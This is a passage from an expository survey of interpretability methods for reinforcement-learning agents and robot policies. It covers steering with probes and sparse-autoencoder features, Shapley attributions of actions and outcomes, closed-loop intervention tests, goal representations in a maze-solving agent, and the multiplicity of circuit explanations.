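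Bush and colleagues' probes predicted about equally well at all three layers, so probe accuracy could not reveal that the effects of steering depended on the layer. They tested steering on another 200 levels, in which the agent normally blocks a corridor by pushing a box onto the target at its entrance. Without intervention, the agent solved none of them. At layer 2, editing the agent's planned path into the corridor often enabled it to solve the level, while editing the box's planned direction worked no better than a random vector. At layer 3, editing the box's direction was more effective than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at or just after layer 2.

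They also report that success fell when they scaled the vectors up too far. The best evidence from these experiments is therefore the comparison between trained and random probes at the same strength, not the highest success rate at any strength.

### A robot policy with inverted features

Some good predictors in the Sokoban experiments had little effect, but Ahmed and colleagues found good predictors whose effect was the opposite of the one expected. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several robot policies and named the resulting features from a list fixed in advance, which included concepts such as "moving along +x". A feature received a name only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active, both on the episodes used to choose the name and on held-out episodes.

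They then steered by clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value, here 1.5 times the largest recorded while fitting the autoencoder. They ran the robot in closed loop, so its changed movements affected what it saw next.

In the policy OpenVLA, clamping a feature usually moved the arm in the direction the feature was named for. Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 motion concepts across three sets of tasks. For 12 of them, clamping a single feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. After 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from where it was without clamping. Clamping other features, or adding a random direction of the same length, never raised the share by more than 0.08.

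Both exceptions were for downward movement, where the share rose from 0.34 to 0.68 in one set of tasks and from 0.35 to 0.54 in another. Adding together all the features named for downward movement raised it to 1.00 in both sets. Combining features was not always better than using one, however. For movement along −x in one set of tasks, the best single feature raised the share from 0.08 to 0.99, but the combined direction raised it only to 0.20.

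On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. The table gives the share of steps along +x for two features from layer 11 of its action expert.

| Clamped feature | No clamp | Feature clamped | Random features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named "+x" | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Labelled "−x", too imprecise to earn the name | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The random features also changed the share, so the comparison with them matters as much as the comparison with no clamp. Both show the inversion. The second clamp also reduced the policy's task success rate from 100 per cent to zero.

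The gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes, suggests that the large clamp did not cause this by pushing the network into an unnatural state. Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient of the action with respect to the layer's activations and compared it with nine named features, whose precision ranged from 0.906 to 0.990, four combinations of features, and four probes trained on labelled examples. All of these directions had a negative cosine with the gradient, between −0.08 and −0.26.

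With 1,024 activations, those cosines are about 2.6 to 8.3 standard deviations below zero. Several of the directions represent the same movement, so they are not independent, but the researchers had chosen them for their predictions, not their cosines. A push along the gradient, only a fifth as long as the activation vector, raised the share of +x steps from 0.38 to 0.88. The features that best predicted a movement were not the ones that best produced it. Among the 20 features that matched the +x gradient best, 14 were labelled "−x", with precision between 0.04 and 0.37.

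Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the inversion lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and that the feature's name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. That conclusion is reasonable for the axis of movement. But an explanation such as "the arm moved along +x because this feature was active" would be wrong about the feature's effect, since activating it more strongly moves the arm the other way.

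The example with the gap and the brightness shows how a perfect predictor can have a negative effect, but the paper does not use it to explain π0.5. The example applies more naturally to the four probes than to the features, because clamping a feature changes the activations along the direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild them. That direction is closer to a writing direction than a reading direction, and in a linear system where everything passes through the layer, a true writing direction would not show this inversion.

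One possible mechanism involves a cause that bypasses the layer. The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of movements through repeated corrections. Suppose that d is the current draft of a movement, h is the layer's copy of it, t is the intended movement, and the next draft is

d + ½(t − h)

Normally the layer's copy h equals the draft d, so the next draft is ½d + ½t, and a high h correctly predicts a high result. But if we raise h by 1 without changing d, the result falls by ½, because the network overcorrects. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59 per cent of the variation in the action expert's activations at the last correction step copied the action being written. This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. A direct test would change the draft and the layer's copy together, then separately.

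A direction can be useful for monitoring even if it lacks the right causal sign. Ahmed and colleagues used the named features of π0.5 to detect failing attempts in simulation. Their monitor caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 6 per cent of successful attempts. Explaining the failures was harder, and the written diagnoses matched the simulator's failure type in only a third of the cases detected.

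The results for OpenVLA and π0.5 show that the same naming procedure can find features with the expected effect in one policy and the opposite effect in another. Both policies learned mainly from demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the results don't show how common such inversions are in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers can check for inversions in any network whose gradients they can compute, by using the gradients to predict the effect of a small push along the direction and comparing it with the effect the direction's name implies.

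## From a single action to behaviour over time

Most of the measurements so far concern a single output at a single moment, such as a logit, an action's probability or a value estimate. But people often want to know, for example, why the agent lost the game or why the robot dropped the cup. These questions concern an episode, which is one complete run of a task from its starting state to success, failure or a time limit. An episode's outcome depends on every action the agent takes and on how the environment responds.

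### Action, value estimate and outcome

Researchers had already applied Shapley values to agents' policies and value functions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) pointed out that neither use shows how much a feature helps the agent to do well. Their general framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), includes a version that measures this contribution, called SVERL-Performance. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) defined separate Shapley values for an action, a value estimate and an outcome, which is the return, or total reward, that the agent goes on to collect.

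All three use the same Shapley formula. They differ in v(S), the quantity that results when only the features in the set S are available:

- for an action, its average probability over the states the agent visits that match those features;
- for a value estimate, the average estimate over the same states;
- for an outcome, the expected return if the agent has only those features whenever it is in this state, and acts normally everywhere else.

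Their main example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car collects 8 points from the first junction onwards and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction leads to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode with −1.

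| Available at the first junction | Probability of turning right | Return | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the probability and the value estimate are averages over the two junctions. The Shapley values of the direction are therefore:

- action: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
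- outcome: ½(8 − 8) + ½(8 − 8) = 0
- value estimate: ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = −0.25

At the first junction, the direction contributes to the right turn, lowers the estimated return and makes no difference to the actual return. At the second, it contributes 0.25 to the action, 2.5 to the outcome and 0.25 to the value estimate. Its contribution to the action is the same at both junctions, but the car needs the direction only at the second.

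The distance has the same values as the direction throughout, because either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart. These are conditional Shapley values, which can be nonzero for a feature the network does not use. If the car follows only the arrow, the interventional Shapley values for the action are 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance. The outcome value of 0 at the first junction also depends on the assumption that the car would drive correctly along the left-hand route, which it never takes.

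Features can matter to the outcome without affecting the value estimate. In Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every state and no square contributes to that estimate. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent must block, and the opponent's two squares make the largest contributions to the outcome.

The contributions can even have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues tested a version of Mastermind in which the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess and to its return, but negatively to the value estimate, because a clue of zero would have shown that the code was BB.

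Averaging the explanations of single actions does not explain an agent's overall behaviour. For example, the direction contributes 0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, which averages to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is zero for every feature and every policy if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. The same result holds for value estimates, but not for outcomes.

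The earlier paper has a better measure of a feature's general importance, the change in return when the feature is hidden in every state. In one small grid, Beechey and colleagues found that the agent's horizontal position contributed 1.43 to performance and its vertical position 0.64. But in one state the vertical position contributed negatively, because knowing it without the horizontal position made a wrong move more likely.

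Calculating Shapley values exactly is practical only for small problems. The largest example is Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, which has about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations for larger problems. Beechey and colleagues warn that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms inside the agent.

### Two equally long routes

Interventions on a network have the same three possible targets. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left square of a 2 × 2 grid and must reach the top-right square in two moves. It normally goes up first with probability 0.95, and steering lowers this to 0.05. Steering therefore has an effect of −0.9 on the first action but no effect on the outcome, because both routes reach the goal in two moves.

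This holds only if the agent also acts correctly on the other route. Suppose it has rarely visited the bottom-right square and makes the correct move there only 60 per cent of the time. Its success rate is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 without steering and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62 with it. The steering has the same effect on the first action as before, but it now causes failures because the agent often makes the wrong second move.

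At the start of a level, the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it was gaining time to plan. When they made it wait for six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 moves or more.

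Replacing a loop changes every action in it but often leaves the rest of the agent's path intact. A saliency map for one step of the loop might correctly show which squares influenced that move, but it would not show that the agent loops because it benefits from the extra time.

### Small changes over a long episode

Suppose an intervention changes each action with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that it changes at least one action in a 100-step episode is

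1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Measuring an intervention's effect on single actions can understate its effect on behaviour over time. If the intervention has a 1 per cent chance of changing each action, nearly two thirds of 100-action episodes will contain at least one change. After the first change, the agent may be in a state it never met in training, where the 1 per cent figure may not apply. If the intervention changes 20 per cent of actions from then on, the average episode will contain about 8 changed actions instead of 1.

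An open-loop test cannot detect this growth. The researcher feeds the altered network observations recorded from a normal run and compares its actions with the original ones, so the altered network's actions do not affect later observations. In a closed-loop test, the altered network controls the agent, so the test includes the consequences of its actions. Claims about outcomes need closed-loop tests, because the same number of changed actions can ruin an episode or make no difference to it.

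Closed-loop results are harder to interpret because, after the first changed action, the altered run differs from the normal one in both its network and its observations. The table gives an example of the probability of jumping at step 50.

| | Observations from the normal run | Observations from the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Altered network | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the closed-loop test, the fall is 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. If we change the network first, the alteration accounts for 0.1 of this and the new observations for 0.7. If we change the observations first, they account for 0.6 and the alteration for 0.2. The splits differ because the two changes interact, which is also why noising and denoising can give different results in activation patching. In either order, most of the fall comes from the new observations, which the agent receives because it is somewhere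 else.

Researchers can fill in such a table by replaying each run's observations through both networks. If the agent has a memory, the replay has to begin at the start of the episode, because the memory also carries effects from earlier steps. Measuring at a single step avoids the problem, so the gradients for π0.5 were a useful check on the closed-loop clamping results.

### Steering an agent with memory

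The Sokoban agent can also undo an intervention over several moves. Unlike compensation inside a single forward pass, this gives it the chance to observe the board again. Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along a route they chose for the first four steps of an almost empty level. When the steering stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. It did the same in most cases where they had steered it towards a worse plan. The steering therefore controlled the agent's moves while it lasted, but usually not how the agent went on to solve the level.

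Steering had a more lasting effect when the agent had no reason to prefer another plan. In a level with two equally good paths, the unsteered agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and then went left. With steering, it consistently kept to the path the researchers chose.

To hold the agent to a longer route, Bush and colleagues repeated their "never" edits at every step, and their direction edit until the agent or box had made the corresponding move. Their high success rates therefore show that sustained steering can control a whole route, but not that a single edit would replace the agent's plan for the rest of the level.

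Repeated edits can also build up in memory. If the memory keeps 90 per cent of an activation from one step to the next, a single addition of 1 fades to 0.35 after ten steps. Adding 1 at every step gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which reaches 6.5 after ten additions and approaches 10. A vector that is harmless when added once may therefore push the network well outside its normal range when added at every step. The minimal edit used by Taufeeque and colleagues limits this build-up because it only raises the probe's reading to a fixed target.

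A researcher can investigate what the agent has stored by steering it briefly, stopping, and continuing to record. If the probe's reading stays changed, the network's memory may be preserving the new plan. If the reading returns to normal but the agent stays on the new route, the cause may be its new position, since the environment can also serve as a memory.

### A memory outside the network

Déletang and colleagues tested for this in one of their six case studies, all of which address questions that cannot be answered by watching the agent. The first section covered two of the others, on the grass and sand maze and on rewards in untested parts of a room. In the remaining three, they investigated what an agent would have done if a different gate had been open, which of two agents was copying the other, and through which chain of events a door's state affected an agent's success.

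In the memory study, an agent starts at one end of a wide corridor, where a tile of grass or sand indicates whether the reward is to the left or the right. It must walk to the far end and turn towards the reward. It can see only one square in each direction, so the tile is out of sight by the time it has to turn. One agent's network had an internal memory and the other's did not.

Both agents solved the task almost every time and took similar paths, moving early to the side of the corridor where the reward would be. Watching them therefore did not reveal that one of them could not remember the tile.

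The experimenters let each agent see the tile and walk three steps, then pushed it to the opposite wall and let it continue. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs with the push and 1,000 without.

| Situation | With internal memory | Without internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push: goes left | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push: goes right | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right: goes left | 0.996 | 0.107 |
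| Sand, pushed to the left: goes right | 0.996 | 0.004 |

After the push, the agent with internal memory went back to the correct side. The other agent had been using its position to keep track of which way to go, so it followed the wrong wall to the wrong end. If the push had only made its choice random, it should have gone the right way about half the time.

A probe on the second agent's activations near the end of the corridor could probably have identified the original tile very accurately, because the nearest wall almost always matched it. A researcher might then have looked for a memory component that did not exist. The push also avoids the mixing problem, since it changes the agent's position but not its network.

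Such experiments are easiest in a simulator. Déletang and colleagues fix the random seed so that a run unfolds identically each time. They can then rewind it to any step, make one change and run a new branch from there.

### Attributing a robot's success

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) used reruns of this kind to attribute a robot's success to its inputs. They studied OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated manipulation tasks. This policy receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the robot's joint and gripper state, and a written instruction. For each task, they divided one successful run into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed. Each combination of a phase and an input forms a block, such as "wrist camera, phase 2".

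They then reran the task from the same starting state with some blocks replaced by uninformative inputs: an average image, an average robot state or an empty instruction. After each change, the robot received new observations from wherever its actions had taken it. A block's Shapley value is its average contribution to the task's success. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and over a million combinations, so they sampled 128 random orderings of the blocks, which takes 2,688 runs.

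In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next, which an average over the whole episode would have hidden. In one group of tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most at the start and the robot's own state mattered most later.

Kim and Park tested their rankings by replacing the top one to five blocks and measuring how far the success rate fell. A larger drop means that the robot needed the blocks ranked highest.

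| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 |
| Random order | 0.278 |

The gap between the first and third rows is direct evidence that a large effect on the next action does not reliably indicate what matters for the outcome. The Shapley values had no clear advantage over removing one block at a time, which needs far fewer runs. They did better in the reverse test, in which the robot received only the highest-ranked blocks, but every method scored poorly there, and the best result was 0.104.

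The study also examined pairs of blocks from different phases. Among 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when it was missing. This 3.3-fold increase is not strong evidence that later inputs compensate for earlier losses, because the pairs were selected for a negative interaction, which by definition means that the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing. Better evidence comes from retesting 38 pairs in new combinations, where the average interaction was still negative, at −0.066.

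Similarity to the original path is a poor measure of whether a robot has overcome an intervention. In 62.5 per cent of the negatively interacting cases that Kim and Park followed up, the later input helped to rescue the task without bringing the gripper back towards its original path. The gripper's path did recover in half of the control cases, where the two blocks hardly interacted.

The method does not resolve the mixing problem. Because the robot takes new observations after every change, each Shapley value is a total effect, which combines the effect of the missing input with the effects of everything that follows from it. This is the right quantity for deciding which inputs the robot needs and when, but it does not show whether a late failure occurred because the network handled the scene badly or because an early mistake had already made recovery impossible. Distinguishing the two would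 require replaying the altered observations with the missing input restored.

The timing of the phases adds another ambiguity. Kim and Park start and end each phase at the same times as in the successful run, so a delayed robot may still be reaching for an object when the "grasping" phase begins. They also tested only one policy, with one successful run per task.

Comparing runs from the same state is much harder with a physical robot, because the scene is difficult to restore exactly and repeated failures can damage the equipment. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, therefore train a model to estimate the result without rerunning the task. The model uses the current image and instruction to predict how much the risk of failure would fall if a particular problem, such as fog or poor lighting, were absent. It represents the scene and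 each visual problem separately, and simulates removing a problem by setting that problem's part of the representation to zero.

For OpenVLA in simulation, the estimates had an average error of 0.095 with one problem present and 0.101 with several. The best of three general-purpose vision-language models had errors of 0.207 and 0.237. These errors are calculated from averages for each combination of problems, so they do not establish that an estimate is right for a particular episode. Each problem in the training data also lasted a whole episode, so if fog appears halfway through a task, the model has to estimate the benefit of clearing it from runs that were foggy from the start.

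## What a successful intervention shows about an agent's goal

Some interventions send an agent to a place that the researcher chose in advance. This does not necessarily mean that the researcher has found the agent's goal inside the network and changed it. The best-known case is a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected the mouse by setting a single activation, and believed they were the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained policy network.

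### Steering the mouse

Mini and colleagues mainly studied one of Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze agents. During this agent's training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The mouse starts at the bottom left. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

Many mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. In about 5,200 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The last is surprising because straight-line distance does not affect how long the walk takes.

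A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers moved the cheese, watched the activations, and found eleven channels whose positive values follow the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

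A second test measured the average change in the action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes, with eleven other channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should. But these channels keep most of their effect when the cheese is in the same place, so they may also carry other information about the maze. Mini and colleagues called these results "somewhat weaker than expected" and suggested they might have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

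To redirect the mouse, they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponds to the chosen square, and kept it there at every step. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the cheese. They measured this with the average probability per step along the direct path to the square:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

where πᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all eleven channels at a lower strength raised it to 0.695. These are not success rates. If every step on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse will walk it without a detour only 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 this rises to 2.6 per cent.

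The edits raised the probability at every distance from the path between the start and the top right corner, but they worked best near it. The team first described the project in a 2023 post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In response to questions about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that the edits would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the cheese must also affect the mouse through activations outside the eleven channels.

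The team also steered with whole vectors. The "cheese vector" is the layer's activations with the cheese present minus those with it absent, recorded with the mouse at the start. Subtracting it at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. The "top-right vector" is the layer's activations for a maze altered so that a path reaches further into the top-right corner, minus those for the original maze. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

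Turner, who supervised the project, tried the top-right vector at several strengths. In one maze, it had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength, but at 20 times full strength the mouse mostly went down or left. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

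### From moving the agent to naming its goal

The reasoning from these results to a claim about the mouse's goal can be set out as follows.

1. Raising channel 55 at some place makes the mouse more likely to go there.
2. The network uses the channel in the same way when nobody interferes with it.
3. The channel represents what the mouse is trying to reach, rather than where the cheese is or which way to step.
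4. The mouse's behaviour across mazes depends on this representation.

Therefore, the channel represents the mouse's goal.

The path probabilities support the claim that the edit attracts the mouse. The resampling test provides evidence that the network normally uses the edited activations. It inserts only values the network itself produces, which avoids much of the concern about a hand-picked value of +5.5. The claim about behaviour across mazes is only partly true, because the mouse often passes up the cheese for the corner, and real cheese attracts it more strongly than the edits do. Mini and colleagues therefore describe several context-dependent goals, which the network represents redundantly.

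None of these results directly shows whether the channel represents a goal, a belief or a command, because changing any of the three can send an agent to the same place.

### Goal, belief and command

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork. Let x = −1 if the cheese is on the left side of the maze and +1 if it is on the right, where the corner also is. The network gives the cheese a weight of w = 2 and the corner a weight of 1. Let r = 1 if each exit leads to its own side, and r = −1 if the corridors cross over. The network computes

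u = r(wx + 1)

and the mouse takes the right exit if u is positive and the left exit if it is negative. Here x is a belief about where the cheese is, w is part of a goal, and u is a command to move.

With the cheese on the left and straight corridors, u = −1 and the mouse goes left. Three edits change u to 3 and send the mouse right: setting x to 1, setting w to −2, or setting u itself to 3. The table shows what happens if we keep each edit and change the maze.

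| Edit | Cheese left, straight corridors | Cheese left, crossed corridors | Cheese right, straight corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | right | right |
| Belief, x = 1 | right | left | right |
| Goal, w = −2 | right | left | left |
| Command, u = 3 | right | right | right |

Changing the corridors shows whether the intervention acts as a command, because a command takes no account of where the exits lead. Moving the cheese distinguishes a false belief from a changed goal. A mouse with a false belief still goes to where it believes the cheese is, while a mouse with a changed goal avoids the cheese wherever it is.

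The maze experiments already include something close to the corridor test. The edit to channel 55 stays the same while the mouse follows a path that needs different turns at different squares. The channel must therefore represent something more like a place, because a command to move in one direction could not produce such a path.

A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector reduced the mouse's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture. In a few mazes the effects differed, so Mini and colleagues regard "hides the cheese" as an approximate description.

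This reading would explain why adding the cheese vector does nothing, as the team suggested in the post: the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal makes no difference. It might also explain why the top-right vector has an effect only when added, which Turner could not account for. This would happen if the later layers treated any signal above 1 as 1 and any signal below 0 as 0. The signal for the cheese would already be 1 because the cheese is present, so only subtraction could change it. With no path into the extreme corner, the signal for that path would be 0, and only addition could change it. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that does have such a path would test this.

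### What the researchers replied

One reader of the post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. A team member answered that several channels record the cheese's position, but each seems to start cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. On this view, each channel is a "perceptual gate" to a different part of the cheese-seeking computation. The team had some evidence that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently, but had not worked out how they use either.

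Another reply defined the motivation as whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place, provided that this place is the cheese's location when there is cheese. Changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be would then count as changing its motivation. Almost anything between the eye and the legs that carries the cheese's position would also be part of the motivation, so this definition removes the distinction the reader had in mind. The same reply added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that do not look like motivation, which is true but does not answer the question.

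The reader said the distinction matters because a more capable agent could respond to the same false belief with many different plans. Editing its beliefs would therefore not give reliable control over what it does, though editing its values might. The team agreed, but said they were more interested in how training produces motivations than in such control.

In the maze agent, it is hard to tell whether a channel encodes the belief "the cheese is here" or the goal "go here", because cheese was always worth reaching in training. A better test would use an agent that has learned to seek cheese when a lamp is green and avoid it when the lamp is red. A channel that encodes a belief about the cheese should respond to it in the same way whatever the lamp's colour, and editing the channel to mark a location when the lamp is red should drive the mouse away from that location. A channel that encodes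 a goal should change with the lamp's colour, and editing it to mark a location should attract the mouse there under either colour. Neither Mini and colleagues' study nor the two follow-up studies described below included this experiment.

Another reader suggested a test that would work on the existing agent. Subtracting the cheese vector from the pixels erases the cheese from the picture. The same subtraction can then be repeated at one layer after another. The layer at which it stops having the same effect as erasing the cheese should be roughly where the network starts to plan its moves. Nobody in the discussion reported a result.

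### Channels that work like commands

A follow-up study looked for the source of the same network's goal misgeneralisation. This means that the network competently pursues the wrong target outside training, as the CoinRun agent does when the coin moves. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which made the route to the cheese start upwards in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, responded very differently to the two mazes. Its total activation was high when the route led up and low when it led elsewhere, even after the researcher rotated the mazes.

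Channel 73 did the same for routes to the right. The table shows what happened at decision squares where its total activation was above 30.

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right | Right leads to the cheese | Right leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner region, as in training | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 33% | 65% |

The last two columns divide the cases where the mouse went right. The later layers turned a high value into a move to the right equally often in both rows, so the failure must arise earlier, when the channel becomes active for a route that leads to the corner. We would expect this if the channel were close to a command.

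The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent without the edit. This shows that the channel causes upward moves, but it is weaker evidence that the channel is responsible for the mouse's mistaken goal. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so almost any edit that makes it less likely to go up would help it reach the bottom right. A useful control would put the cheese at the top left, where the same edit should make the mouse find it less often.

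These results suggest that the network represents the cheese's position about halfway through its layers and something close to a command near the end. In the fork example, the goal lies between these two points, in the weights that determine how much the cheese counts relative to the corner. Neither study isolated those weights.

### An agent with several targets

The maze agent has only one kind of object to find. To see how an agent chooses between targets, researchers in a later study trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. The maze results give some reason to expect a separate set of channels for each object.

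In one experiment, each object in turn was placed at the end of the same corridor, and the agent was made to take the same steps towards it. The same channels responded to every object, but at different levels. The average correlation between a channel's activity with one object and its activity with another was 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in a second. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers did not find separate features for the objects either.

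The researchers then added the same constant to every activation in a layer. They tested this in a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object.

| Constant added to the fourth convolutional layer | Object most affected | Share of trials in which the agent chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | red key | 52% |

The third row makes it hard to describe this shift as a desire for the green key, though someone who knew only the second row might do so. The same direction leads the agent to a different key when its sign changes. Similarly, in Hewitt's experiments, one vector steered a language model towards different tasks at different strengths.

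The activations during normal play suggest a better explanation. Large negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the layer resemble its state later in the game, when the agent has the blue key and needs the green one. The edit seems to change the network's record of its progress, which is closer to a belief than a goal. This does not explain why adding a negative constant leads the agent to the red key, and the researchers were also unsure why.

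They tested this mechanism, which they call spatial gating, by setting the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze. The agent went to the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough for this effect. The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places of interest and as suppressing later targets. The experiment favours the first description, because removing a suppressing signal should attract the agent to an arm.

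Zero is within these activations' normal range, so zeroing them gives better causal evidence than the constants do. It is also better evidence than another set of edits in the same study, most of which needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The study covers one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in training. Still, it shows that the maze agent may have dedicated channels because it has only one thing to look for.

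### Many explanations for the same network

Better experiments can rule out some competing explanations but may still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could ever single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

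A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. Its first layer has two units, p and q, where p is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and q is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A unit in the next layer takes p and q as its inputs.

| Inputs | p | q | "p or q" | "copy p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

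Both readings of the later unit fit every row, because they differ only when p is 0 and q is 1, and no input produces that combination. The reading also depends on the threshold the analyst chooses for converting the unit's continuous activation to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.777, the unit computes one of the operations in the table. With a threshold of 0.987, it is 1 only when p is 1 and q is 0, which is already the answer to XOR. This circuit alone has 24 valid readings.

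An intervention could separate "p or q" from "copy p" by taking p from one run and q from another. But Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the first network, including some for each algorithm.

The problem became worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the other strategy rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, but the numbers stayed large. This suggests that a network with more to do may have less room for alternatives.

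Other researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups a typical demonstration would report. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

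### A map that fits any algorithm

To look for an algorithm in a network, a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any one-to-one map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

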